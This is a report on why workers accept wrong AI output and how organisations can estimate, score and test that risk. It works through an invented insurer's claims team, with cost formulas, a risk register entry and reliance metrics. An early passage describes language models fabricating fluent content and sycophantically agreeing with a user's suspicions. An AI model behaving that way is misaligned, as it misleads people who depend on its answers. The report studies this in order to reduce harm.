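Readers often use the quality of writing to judge whether the writer knows the subject. This works fairly well with people, because a junior colleague who doesn't understand a policy exclusion will usually write something vague about it. But a language model can describe an exclusion that doesn't exist as smoothly as one that does. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that they imitate experts by adding citations and organising their answers neatly. They cite an incident in which lawyers submitted a court brief containing six non-existent cases that a language model had generated.

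Models also tend to agree with the people who use them, which is known as sycophancy. For example, a claims handler who already suspects fraud might ask a chatbot whether a claim looks suspicious. If it lists reasons for suspicion, she may treat this as a second opinion, even though her own question prompted it. A colleague who asked whether the same claim looked genuine might get a reassuring answer. Either answer would strengthen a belief that the person asking should be testing.

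Chatbots' versatility also makes their limits harder to see. A pocket calculator can't draft a letter, but a chatbot will attempt almost any task, through the same interface and in the same tone. People who have seen it do one job well may assume that it can do the next. The consultants had no obvious sign that the spreadsheet case differed from the work GPT-4 did well.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments above do not establish how much fluency matters. Shaw and Nave suggest that confident, fluent answers discourage scrutiny, but their chatbot always presented its wrong answers confidently, so they could not compare them with hesitant ones. The physicians' trial did not compare styles of advice either.

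The product around the model can make errors harder or easier to notice. Most chatbot text looks equally certain, and developers still struggle to calculate how likely a given sentence is to be true. A follow-up trial suggests that people accept errors partly because they lack signals of reliability. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a later model, with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who also saw information about the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

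Convenience can also lead people to accept wrong output. If the invented insurer's software shows the AI summary next to an "Approve" button, while opening the original file takes three clicks and a search, approving the summary is much easier than checking it. The designer may have meant only to save time. A button that copies an AI-written paragraph straight into a letter has a similar effect, because the handler no longer has to read the text closely enough to retype it.

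Features that look like safeguards can also mislead. Microsoft warns that explanations may increase trust even when they are incorrect, and that people may trust an output more just because it has sources attached. Users may also get a false sense of security if they don't know that AI is involved. The chief constable in Birmingham thought that the fictitious football match had come from a Google search, so he had less reason to worry that it was invented than if he had known that Copilot was involved.

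Microsoft's guide for product builders says that overreliance happens "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors". The focus on design suits that audience, but it is an incomplete explanation for an employer because experience and workload also matter. A screen that works well for an experienced handler with ten claims to decide can work badly for a new one with forty.

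### Knowledge, trust and attention

A person who does not know a task well has little to compare the output with. An experienced claims handler may notice that the summary of a subsidence claim never mentions a surveyor, because such claims normally involve one, but to a newcomer the same summary looks tidy and complete. Microsoft's list of factors that increase the risk of overreliance includes low familiarity with the task, lack of expertise in the field, poor understanding of AI and high overall trust in it.

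Expertise reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The physicians and consultants were all professionals, but they had difficulty because a specialist can often tell that an answer is possible and still need to do more work to find out whether it is true. For example, even an experienced claims handler would find a date of loss in March as plausible as one in April, and would have to check which was correct.

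Trust in AI has a clearer statistical link to accepting its errors than most other personal traits do. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, which covered 1,372 people, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so.

But participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Someone who has just followed a chatbot seven times may describe it as trustworthy for that reason. Skitka's students underrated their automated aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions, which suggests that scepticism offers limited protection. An employer that lowers people's trust in AI may reduce accepted errors somewhat, but may also lead them to ignore good advice.

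For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. Many said they had shifted from doing tasks to overseeing them, checking facts and adapting the AI's text to their needs.

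The survey covers real jobs, which the experiments do not, but Lee and colleagues asked people to remember and judge their own thinking rather than counting the errors they accepted. They first showed people examples of what critical thinking with AI might look like. A person who never noticed skipping a check could not report it. Conversely, as Lee and colleagues point out, someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have thought carefully before deciding that it needed no changes. The survey was also taken at one time, so it could not show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. People may use AI with confidence mainly on tasks that need little thought.

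Even careful people have limited attention and can't verify everything, so they concentrate on what seems most likely to be wrong or where a mistake would be most serious. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that when a task demands more than someone can process, the person may fall back on the AI's answer. This is often sensible. A claims handler who trusts the tool on a £90 claim for a broken window and spends the time saved on a house fire claim may be using her time better than one who checks both equally.

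Shaw and Nave call accepting an answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. They accept that surrender can be reasonable when the AI is better than the person. The distinction is useful, but their way of measuring it is crude. They count it as surrender whenever a participant followed a wrong answer, which happened 73.2% of the time when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Some of those participants may have studied the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Encouraging them to think more would not necessarily help, because they needed a way to find out that the explanation was false.

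### Deadlines and official approval

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether time pressure, the most obvious cause at work, makes people accept wrong AI output. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and another 257 as long as they liked. Without the chatbot, the deadline reduced correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with a deadline and 74.6% without one.

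In the pooled data, however, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without a deadline. They were also more likely to reject the wrong answer and then give another wrong one. This suggests that time pressure interfered more with working out the right answer than with doubting the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

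Employers should therefore expect extra time to help people correct errors, but not to make them suspicious of output that looks fine, since most participants with unlimited time also followed the wrong answer. Unlike the pressure of a 30-second timer, pressure at work builds up over a day of targets and interruptions, and people learn which checks they can skip without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues' respondents named time pressure and the limits of their job as reasons for not thinking critically about AI output. Someone who believes that quality control is another team's responsibility has little reason to check the output.

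Shared responsibility can make this worse. If the handler assumes the software team tested the summary, and the auditor assumes the handler read the file, the summary may go unchecked. The protocol for the physicians' trial, *Trust or Verify?*, suggests that long shifts, reduced vigilance and shared responsibility make doctors more likely to accept AI recommendations uncritically. These remain hypotheses, because the trial did not compare long shifts with short ones or shared responsibility with sole responsibility.

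Official approval also affects what staff believe. When an employer buys an AI tool, installs it on every computer and sets targets for using it, staff may reasonably conclude that somebody has checked that it works. Ibrahim and colleagues note that organisations which treat AI as authoritative can give people the impression that oversight is unnecessary or impossible. But approval often covers less than staff assume. The invented insurer's technology department might have approved the summary tool because it stored personal data securely, without counting the mistakes in its summaries, and a handler who sees the company logo on the tool would have no way of knowing this.

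The argument that an employer's endorsement leads people to accept a tool's wrong output is stronger than the evidence for it. Neither Shaw and Nave nor the researchers in Pakistan compared a tool that an employer had endorsed with one that it hadn't. The insurer can still easily ask its own handlers what they think the approval covered.

Finally, many people never learn that they accepted an error. If a summary omits an earlier claim and the handler pays, the file closes and she has one more experience in which trusting the tool seemed to work. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received money for correct answers and immediate feedback on every answer. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who received neither. The experiment does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Most workplaces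 provide little of either for checking a summary properly.

Several of these causes can produce the same accepted error. A claims handler might make a wrong decision when faced with an unfamiliar claim, a fluent AI summary and a tight deadline. An investigator will probably find the deadline easiest to blame because it appears in the records, but the handler might have made the same mistake with more time.

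### Would better models end the problem?

When a model makes fewer errors, people have fewer to miss, and a perfect model would end overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong output. This is a strong argument for improving the model, and people who worry about overreliance sometimes underrate it. Replacing a poor tool may protect claimants better than any amount of training in how to check it.

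Some doctors question whether people should check the best systems at all. In August 2026 Medical Economics reported on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which argued that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. In such cases, a reviewer will tend to replace more right answers than wrong ones. But this condition is hard to meet, because an AI system may be better on average and still be worse on an identifiable group of cases, or lack information that the reviewer has, such as what a claimant said by phone.

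The usual objection to relying on better models is that people will stop looking for errors once they become rare. This may be true without defeating the argument. Suppose that the invented claims team had begun with a worse tool, which got 10% of its summaries wrong, and that handlers caught 60% of those errors. The insurer then buys a better tool that gets 2% wrong. Handlers relax, and their catch rate falls to 20%. The share of summaries with an uncaught error is:

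uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With the old tool, 10% of summaries contained errors and handlers missed 40% of those, so 4% of all summaries had an uncaught error. With the new tool, 2% contain errors and handlers miss 80% of those, which leaves 1.6%. Claimants are better off even though handlers have become much worse at catching errors. The new tool would be safer even if handlers caught nothing, because its total error rate of 2% is lower than the old tool's 4% rate of uncaught errors.

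A smaller improvement would not offer the same protection. If the new tool got 6% of summaries wrong and the catch rate still fell to 20%, the share of summaries with uncaught errors would rise to 4.8%. An insurer choosing a new tool should therefore compare its error rate with both the old tool's error rate and the share of summaries that now have uncaught errors. If the new error rate is below that share, a decline in checking cannot make the result worse for the same work. Otherwise, the result depends on how well staff check the summaries.

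It is uncertain how much less often people catch errors when errors are rare. Microsoft says that rare mistakes might be harder to detect, but gives no figures. In the experiments with planted errors, mistakes were common. About half of the chatbot's answers to the puzzles were wrong, as were half of the recommendations given to one group of physicians. If people follow bad advice that often when it is common, there is little reason to expect them to do better when it is rare, but how often they would catch errors if only 2% of answers were wrong cannot be calculated from these results.

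There are at least two reasons to expect a fall. The first is that checking becomes less rewarding. If comparing a summary with the file takes four minutes, a handler who checks everything will come across a wrong summary about every 40 minutes with the old tool and every three hours and twenty minutes with the new one. Bainbridge's point about operators watching a display where almost nothing happens applies well here.

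The second is that the obvious errors may disappear first. Of the old tool's 100 errors in 1,000 summaries, perhaps 50 are obvious, such as the wrong claimant's name, and handlers catch 45 of them. The other 50 are plausible, such as a missing earlier claim, and handlers catch 15, which brings the overall catch rate to 60%. If the new tool's 20 errors are all plausible, handlers who are as careful as before will catch about six of them, or 30%. Only the further drop to 20% would come from less checking, so blaming the whole decline on complacency would be unfair to staff.

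Better models can still lead to more total harm, because organisations tend to use a good tool more often and for more important work. Total harm depends on the number of outputs and the harm each uncaught error does, as well as on the two rates. In the invented case, the new tool reduces the rate of uncaught errors by a factor of 2.5, so total harm rises if the insurer uses it more than 2.5 times as much, or if the average uncaught error does more than 2.5 times as much harm. Smaller increases in both can together have the same effect.

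| Invented case | Summaries a month | Wrong | Uncaught | Average loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | £500 | £20,000 |
| New tool, same work | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | £500 | £8,000 |
| New tool, three times the volume | 3,000 | 60 | 48 | £500 | £24,000 |
| New tool, larger claims | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | £1,500 | £24,000 |
| New tool after a faulty update | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | £500 | £40,000 |

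The row for higher volume needs careful reading because people also make mistakes without AI. Suppose handlers previously read the additional 2,000 files themselves and got 3% of the decisions wrong. They made 60 mistakes a month on those files and another 40 by accepting the old tool's errors. With the new tool on all 3,000 claims, 48 uncaught errors replace those 100 mistakes, so harm to claimants falls even though harm from AI errors rises. The rise in harm from AI errors is a real loss only if the additional work was done better without the tool or was not worth doing.

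A tool's error rate can rise without warning, because developers change their models and the forms and policies that the tool has to read also change. If the new tool's error rate returned to 10% while handlers still caught only one error in five, 80 wrong summaries would get past them each month, twice as many as with the old tool. Years of good performance would have made the handlers less able to notice the rise, so an insurer that counted on them to catch a faulty update would be relying on them when they had had the least practice. AHRQ, the US health research agency, cautions that human review of AI depends on people being effective and consistent reviewers, which they are not always.

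## Finding and rating the uses at risk

An organisation can find out where overreliance might do harm by listing what people do with AI output, then working out what would happen if that output were wrong. It should rate each use separately, because an employee may ask the same chatbot to shorten an email in the morning and to interpret a policy exclusion in the afternoon. The work has six steps:

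1. List the ways people actually use AI, including ways that nobody approved.
2. For each use, ask who relies on the output and for what decision.
3. Ask how anyone would notice an error.
4. Rate the use by how often errors get through and how much harm they do.
5. Choose an owner who has the power to change how people work.
6. Record the rating, the evidence for it and the date of the next review.

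A team that starts by scoring its approved tools will miss the uses it does not know about, and nobody has designed checks for those uses.

### What people do with the output

An employer can tell from its software licences which tools it has bought, but not how staff use them. Senior managers may not know either, as the case of West Midlands Police and Copilot showed.

*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) describes a better approach, which a UK government team used when it introduced Assist, a generative AI tool for communications staff. The team surveyed and interviewed users, and read random samples of their prompts with the names removed. Many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans, so the team could ask whether Assist was good at those two tasks. Prompts are probably better evidence than surveys because people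 forget what they typed, or prefer not to admit it. But prompts from an approved tool don't show what staff do with a free chatbot on their own phones.

To find unapproved uses, an employer has to make it safe for staff to admit them. TechRadar's *What happens when AI is confidently wrong in the workplace?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, recommends mapping such uses and then offering approved alternatives instead of banning AI outright. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice makes sense because staff who expect a ban have good reason to hide what they do. It is also better to ask staff which tasks they did last week with a chatbot, search assistant or writing aid, and what they did with the results, than to ask "Do you use AI?" Someone who thinks of Copilot as a search engine may truthfully answer no to that question.

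The invented insurer might end up with a list like this:

| Use | Approved? | Who relies on the output, and for what | How an error would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of claim files | Yes | Handlers, to decide payments | A handler opens the file, or a claimant complains |
| Draft letters explaining decisions | Yes | Claimants, to decide whether to appeal | A claimant knows the policy wording |
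| Customer chatbot on what policies cover | Yes | Customers, to decide whether to claim | Rarely, because a customer wrongly told "no" may never claim |
| Translation of foreign repair invoices | No | Handlers, to decide what to reimburse | Hardly ever, because nobody on the team reads the language |
| Asking a chatbot whether a claim looks fraudulent | No | Investigators, to decide whom to investigate | An investigation finds nothing, months later |
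| Notes of team meetings | Yes | The team, to remember who agreed to do what | Someone who attended reads them |

The person who relies on an AI output is often not the one who asked for it. An investigator at an insurer, for example, may receive a fraud referral without knowing that a chatbot suggested it. Interviewing only the people who type the prompts would miss the investigator's reliance on the chatbot, so the insurer should follow each output until somebody uses it to make a decision.

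The last column is the most useful for deciding where to look first. A chatbot may translate invoices more accurately than the summary tool reads claim files, but nobody on the team would notice when the chatbot got a figure wrong. Complaints are an unreliable substitute for a check because claimants who receive too much seldom report it.

### Two published methods

The toolkit from Government Communications has five steps. An organisation forms a working group with varied skills, uses prompt questions to think of possible risks, ranks them, decides how to monitor and reduce them, and then holds regular reviews. The questions fall into six categories:

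- quality assurance
- task-tool mismatch, meaning the use of a tool for work it does badly
- perceptions, emotions and signalling
- workflow and organisational challenges
- ethics
- human connection and technological overreliance.

The place to start looking for overreliance in this report's sense is quality assurance, which covers people using inaccurate output in their work. The category with "overreliance" in its name is mainly about replacing people with technology, or choosing a technical solution to a problem that needs a different one. Dependence and the loss of skills come under workflow. A manager who assigned only the workflow category could therefore leave no one responsible for inaccurate summaries.

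The toolkit's strength is that it traces harm to ordinary decisions. In one of its invented examples, a manager called Sarah uses an AI tool to score job applications. Her employer bought the tool and made the training optional. Sarah trusted the scores, partly because her employer had provided the tool. She didn't ask a second person to check them, though her employer could have required this.

The Assist team thought of more than 100 hypothetical risks. In workshops, members ranked them by expected likelihood and severity, and kept 33 as priorities. Each member took charge of one category. The team meets every fortnight for 45 minutes to review the risks, and has dropped some that did not materialise and added others. A small team can realistically do this much work, and holding a separate meeting prevents other business from taking up the time.

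But 45 minutes divided among 33 risks is less than a minute and a half each, so the meeting relies on members to report what they have noticed. That works well for staff complaints or low take-up but badly for overreliance, because members can't report an error that everyone has accepted. The team also tracks risks through data such as login rates and survey answers, which can show who uses Assist but not whether they accept its mistakes. The toolkit gives no figures on whether wrong output did less harm after the team introduced its safeguards.

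Microsoft has a narrower method, which starts with the AI product's output. Under its framework, product teams identify what mistakes the product can make, how often it makes them and how easily users can detect them. They then consider what happens when users accept the mistakes, and which users are most likely to do so. To find out, they measure the system, attack it to find faults, collect user feedback and run surveys. They write a short statement of the risk and imagine the news headline that might appear if users relied on the product too much.

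The framework then sets three design goals: give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signal when they should check its output, and make checking easier. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived these goals from obstacles to appropriate reliance found in several studies. Microsoft warns that many remedies can backfire and tells teams to test them with users, so completing the framework does not show that a product is safe.

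If the invented insurer used Microsoft's questions, it would probably find that summaries sometimes omit earlier claims and that the omissions are hard to see. But because the framework is for product builders, it does not cover whether a manager allows enough time to open the file. Government Communications asks about time pressure, expertise and plans to cut staff. Microsoft also limits its method to output grounded in a reliable source, such as a database or web search results, so the method suits a summary of a claim file better than a chatbot's opinion on whether a claimant is lying.

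The headline exercise is biased towards single disasters and can miss smaller errors that no newspaper would report, such as an insurer making six wrong payments in a month. A deploying organisation could use the two methods together, applying Microsoft's questions to each output and the UK toolkit to the conditions in which people use it. Neither method estimates what the errors cost, which makes it hard to decide how much checking is worth paying for.

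### What uncaught errors cost

The calculation needs five numbers: how many outputs people use, what share contain errors, what share of those errors people catch, how many of the uncaught errors cause a loss, and how large that loss is. In this example, the invented claims team is larger and less careful than before. It handles 2,000 AI summaries a month, and 5% of them contain a material error. An error is "material" here if it concerns any fact that matters to the claim, even if it wouldn't change the decision.

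The team therefore receives 100 summaries with errors each month. Handlers catch 40 of the errors and miss 60. One in ten of the missed errors changes a payment, by £800 on average, so the team makes six wrong payments and loses £4,800 a month. Each missed error costs £80 on average, although most cost nothing.

Suppose the insurer gives handlers three more minutes to compare each summary with its file. For 2,000 files a month, this takes 100 hours and costs £3,000 at £30 an hour. If the catch rate rises to 80%, handlers catch another 40 errors, which saves the insurer £3,200, only £200 a month more than the extra time costs.

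But errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose that 80 of the 100 errors are in 500 files that staff can identify in advance, such as long files and files from repeat claimants. The same check on those files takes 25 hours and costs £750. Handlers catch 32 more errors and save £2,560, a net gain of £1,810. Extending the check to the other 1,500 files would cost another £2,250 and save £640.

The same formula works for either plan:

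net gain = (errors in the checked files × rise in catch rate × share that cause a loss × average loss) − cost of checking

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

| Assumption changed | Net monthly gain from checking all 2,000 files | Net monthly gain from checking the 500 files |
|---|---|---|
| None | £200 | £1,810 |
| Catch rate rises only to 60% | −£1,400 | £530 |
| Better tool, with errors in 2% of summaries | −£1,720 | £274 |
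| Check takes six minutes | −£2,800 | £1,060 |
| The 500 files hold only 25 of the 100 errors | £200 | £50 |
| Average loss is £3,000 | £9,000 | £8,850 |

The catch rate after the change is the least reliable estimate, because the insurer has to guess it before trying the check. Checking every file is worth its cost only if the rate reaches at least 77.5%. Extra time alone may not raise it that far, since people without a deadline in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it. The targeted check is worth its cost once the rate passes about 52%, so the rate can fall much further below the insurer's guess before the check stops being worthwhile.

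Targeting depends on knowing where the errors are. If the summaries of the 500 files contain no more errors than the others, most of the advantage disappears. The insurer could find out by comparing a random sample of summaries with their files and counting the errors for each type of claim. It should keep sampling the files it has decided not to check, because a new version of the tool may make different mistakes.

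The insurer also has to decide whose losses to count. Suppose four of the six wrong payments are too low and two are too high. The insurer loses £1,600 on the overpayments, while claimants lose £3,200 on the underpayments, which appears in the insurer's accounts as lower spending. If the insurer counted only its own losses, the full check would not seem worth its cost, and the insurer would profit from some of its own mistakes. A fair calculation adds the overpayments and underpayments together.

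Even then, an average loss of £800 could come from very different months. The team might make six payments that are each wrong by £800, or five wrong by £60 each and one wrong by £4,500. In the second case, requiring someone to read the file before the team decides any large claim would prevent most of the loss, while a general check on long files might prevent very little.

Very rare cases may not appear in the average. Suppose once every four years a summary leaves out a fact that proves a family's fire claim is valid, and the handler wrongly refuses £240,000. Spread over 48 months, that adds £5,000 a month, more than all the ordinary errors together. A three-month trial would have about a 94% chance of containing no such case. The money is only part of the harm, since the family might have nowhere to live while they appealed.

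The insurer should therefore check some files because they are likely to contain errors and others because a mistake would be disastrous. If 40 claims a month are large enough for a mistake to be disastrous, spending 20 minutes reading each file would cost £400 a month. The insurer can't use the formula to justify that expense from three months of records, because the kind of mistake these checks are meant to catch probably hasn't happened yet.

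### Turning the estimate into a score

Managers need a common scale to compare this risk with others, such as a data leak or a failed supplier. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published for public bodies in September, provides one. Teams score likelihood from 1 (a chance below 5%) to 5 (above 80%), score impact from 1 to 5, and multiply the two. A financial loss to the organisation scores 1 if it is below £10,000, 2 up to £50,000, 3 up to £200,000, 4 up to £1 million and 5 above that. The bands for costs to a citizen are lower, and the highest starts at £100,000.

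For the invented claims team, further wrong payments are almost certain, so likelihood is 5. One month's loss of £4,800 has an impact of 1, which gives a score of 5. A year's loss of £57,600 has an impact of 3, which gives 15. The toolkit's bands do not state a period, so an organisation has to choose one and use it for every risk. Otherwise a team could lower its score by reporting monthly.

The wrongly refused fire claim also scores 15. A case that happens once in four years on average has a little over a one in five chance of happening in any single year, so its likelihood is 3, and the harm to the family puts its impact at 5. A steady series of small losses and an unlikely disaster therefore have the same score, but they need different controls and should have separate entries in the register.

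Scores are also too coarse for choosing between controls. Checking every file would reduce the yearly loss to £19,200, and checking the 500 files would reduce it to £26,880. The remaining risk has an impact of 2 and a total score of 10 in both cases, although checking every file costs four times as much. The score is useful for showing a board which risks need attention, but the person choosing a remedy should use the estimate in pounds.

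Organisations also cannot tell from a score alone whether a risk is acceptable. The UK Government tells them to compare the risk with their risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to take, and considers defining that appetite the most difficult part of the process. Its five levels run from "averse" to "eager", but a phrase such as "cautious about financial loss" would not help a claims manager much. The insurer could instead tolerate up to £30,000 a year in wrong payments and require a second person to read the file before anyone refuses a claim above £50,000. If the targeted check worked as planned, it would only just keep wrong payments within the £30,000 limit.

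### A complete register entry

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) gives a template for a cybersecurity risk register that works for overreliance with a few additions. Each entry has an identifier, description, category, priority, owner and status. It also records the risk's likelihood and impact, a rating that combines them, and the type, cost and description of the response. NIST suggests keeping assumptions, dates and other details in a separate record so that the register stays short.

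For overreliance, it is safer to keep the main evidence in the entry, because without it a rating based on an untested catch rate looks the same as one based on a measured rate. The entry below is for the fictional claims team's ordinary errors.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and priority | CL-07, high |
| Description | Handlers accept AI summaries that contain material errors or omissions, so the insurer pays claimants too much or too little |
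| Use covered | Summaries of home-insurance claims, 2,000 a month; not letters, translations or the customer chatbot |
| Category | Human oversight |
| Existing control | Handlers can open the file, but no rule says when they must; they catch 40% of errors |
| Likelihood | 5, with about six wrong payments a month |
| Impact | 3, about £57,600 a year, including underpayments |
| Current rating | 15 |
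| Evidence for the error rate | In September 2026 the audit team compared 400 summaries with their files and found 20 material errors |
| Evidence for the catch rate | Handlers caught 20 of 50 errors that the audit team had planted |
| Evidence for the loss | Of 60 missed errors in closed claims, six changed a payment, by £800 on average; low confidence, because six is a small number |
| Response type | Limitation, meaning action to reduce the risk |
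| Response | Handlers spend three more minutes comparing the summary with the file on the 500 claims most likely to contain errors |
| Cost | 25 hours a month, or £750 |
| Target residual risk | 28 missed errors and £2,240 a month; rating 10 |
| Owner | Head of claims operations |
| Independent check | The risk manager confirms the error count and catch rate |
| Status | Check began on 5 October 2026; effect not yet known |
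| Next review | 7 December 2026, or sooner if the developer changes the model, volume passes 2,500 a month, the tool takes on a new type of claim, or one wrong payment exceeds £10,000 |
| Related entry | CL-08, wrong decisions on very large claims |

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls take effect. The entry gives only a target for it, because the insurer doesn't yet know whether the check works. By December the audit team should have repeated its test with planted errors, and the risk manager can then replace the target with a measured figure. If handlers now catch 60% of the errors in the 500 files, the team will still miss 44 errors a month, at a yearly loss of £42,240. The rating will fall to 10 as planned, but the loss will exceed the insurer's limit of £30,000.

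NIST describes the risk owner as the party responsible and accountable for keeping the risk within the organisation's requirements. The owner may work with a separate risk manager who monitors the response. In the entry above, the owner is the head of claims operations, who can make the 25 hours available. The Assist team gave each member one category, which suited a project team that could itself change the tool, the training and the guidance.

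An organisation without a register can start with the spreadsheet that accompanies the Assist team's toolkit in the UK Government's *A human-centred approach to scaling and de-risking AI tools* (2025). The organisation may need to add columns for the use, the catch rate and the evidence.

### How ratings go wrong

Organisations often make the mistake of rating the model instead of its use. If a supplier reports that its model is 95% accurate, the insurer might mark the tool as low risk and apply that rating to everything staff do with it. But an error in the meeting notes would cause a moment's confusion, while the same kind of error in a claim summary could cost somebody £240,000. The Australian Government's *Risk assessment for use of AI* tells agencies that an assessment should reflect the scope, function and controls of the particular use. A supplier's accuracy figure is still useful,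 but it covers only one of the five numbers in the calculation, and the supplier may have measured it on documents very different from the insurer's.

Another mistake is to count human review as a control without evidence that the reviewers catch errors. Suppose the insurer had assumed that its handlers catch 95% of errors. It would have expected five missed errors a month and a loss of £4,800 a year, which rates as an impact of 1. The score would have been 5 instead of 15, and the risk would probably never have reached the board. To justify the lower score, the insurer would need a measured catch rate and reason to believe that its handlers have the time, knowledge and authority to act on what they find.

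The UK Government's toolkit makes a helpful distinction between two responses to invented or misleading content. It classes telling end users to check the content as "transference", which means shifting responsibility to somebody else, and training users to detect errors as "limitation", which means reducing the risk. The toolkit is not entirely consistent, since it also classes a policy on the required level of human involvement as limitation. The distinction is still sound, because an instruction to check every summary changes who gets the blame for a missed error but may not reduce the number of missed errors.

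Organisations also update their scores too early or not at all. A manager may enter the target rating as the current one when she announces the new check, before anybody has carried it out. The score may also stay the same when the use later changes. If the insurer extended its tool to motor claims and the volume rose to 8,000 summaries a month, the loss without the new check would be £230,400 a year at the same error and catch rates. Impact would rise to 4 and the score to 20. The volume limit in the entry would trigger a review at 2,501 summaries, long before the loss grew that large, but only if somebody tracks the volume.

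## Testing whether people overrely

The most direct way to test whether people overrely on an AI system is to give them outputs with known errors and count the errors they accept. Asking people how much they rely on the system is easier but much less informative. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Even perfectly accurate ratings of this kind would not separate reliance on right answers from reliance on wrong ones.

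### A test with planted errors

The invented insurer's risk register relied on a small test in which claims handlers caught 20 of 50 planted errors. The register did not record how many correct summaries they rejected, and a handler who rejected 40% of all summaries at random would have caught the same share. Suppose the audit team now runs a fuller test with 200 summaries, 40 of them wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected or corrected | Total |
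|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Correct summaries | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

Three rates come from this table:

agreement rate = accepted outputs ÷ all outputs = 176 ÷ 200 = 88%

share of errors accepted = accepted wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs = 24 ÷ 40 = 60%

share of correct outputs rejected = rejected correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs = 8 ÷ 160 = 5%

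The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect because nobody has to know which outputs were right, but for the same reason it reveals little about overreliance. Handlers who accepted 176 summaries could have let through anywhere from 16 to all 40 of the errors. The rate also depends on how often the tool makes errors. A perfect reviewer would accept 80% of the summaries in this test but 95% in the team's ordinary work, where one summary in twenty contains a material error.

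The 60% figure measures overreliance directly, but it comes from only 40 errors. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 45% to 74%. This interval is too narrow if each handler sees several errors, because some handlers are consistently more careful than others. With ten handlers seeing four errors each, and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same handler, the 40 errors give only as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 41% to 77%.

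Even if handlers at this insurer reject only 5% of correct summaries, most of their rejections would be unnecessary. In a normal month, 1,900 of 2,000 summaries are correct, so handlers would reject 95 correct summaries while catching 40 real errors. Rewarding handlers only for catching errors would probably lead them to reject more correct summaries.

### Asking for an answer first

A planted-error test does not show what people would have decided without the AI. To find that out, researchers usually record each person's first answer before showing the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

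Suppose the invented insurer runs a second test, with 200 claims. Handlers read each file and decide whether to pay, then see an AI recommendation and may change their minds. The recommendation is right for 160 claims and wrong for 40.

| First answer | AI recommendation | Claims | What handlers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | Keep the right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keep the wrong answer |
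| Wrong | Right | 50 | Switch in 40, keep the wrong answer in 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Hold firm in 12, switch to the wrong answer in 18 |

The final decision matches the recommendation in 178 cases, an agreement rate of 89%. But in 120 of those cases the handlers had already reached the same answer alone. The switch fraction, as defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), leaves these out:

switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer ÷ decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's = 58 ÷ 80 = 72.5%

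*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) points out that this is a stricter measure than agreement because the person has to change an answer deliberately. The measure estimates the reliance level γ that Guo and colleagues defined, but it does not show whether people switched when they should have. The same 58 switches could be all 50 useful ones and eight harmful ones, or 28 useful and 30 harmful.

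Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that keep these apart. The first covers cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right answer ÷ all such cases = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8

The second covers cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong:

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the right answer ÷ all such cases = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4

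The invented handlers make good use of correct advice, but wrong advice leads them to abandon a right answer more often than not. The ideal is a score of 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach it in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could recognise.

They tested the measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews on which its advice was wrong half the time. Participants given only the advice scored about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance, so their main error was ignoring good advice. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. That group scored 0.39 on relative AI reliance, with no significant change in relative self-reliance. On their own, participants were right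 only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the scores are weak evidence of how experienced reviewers would behave.

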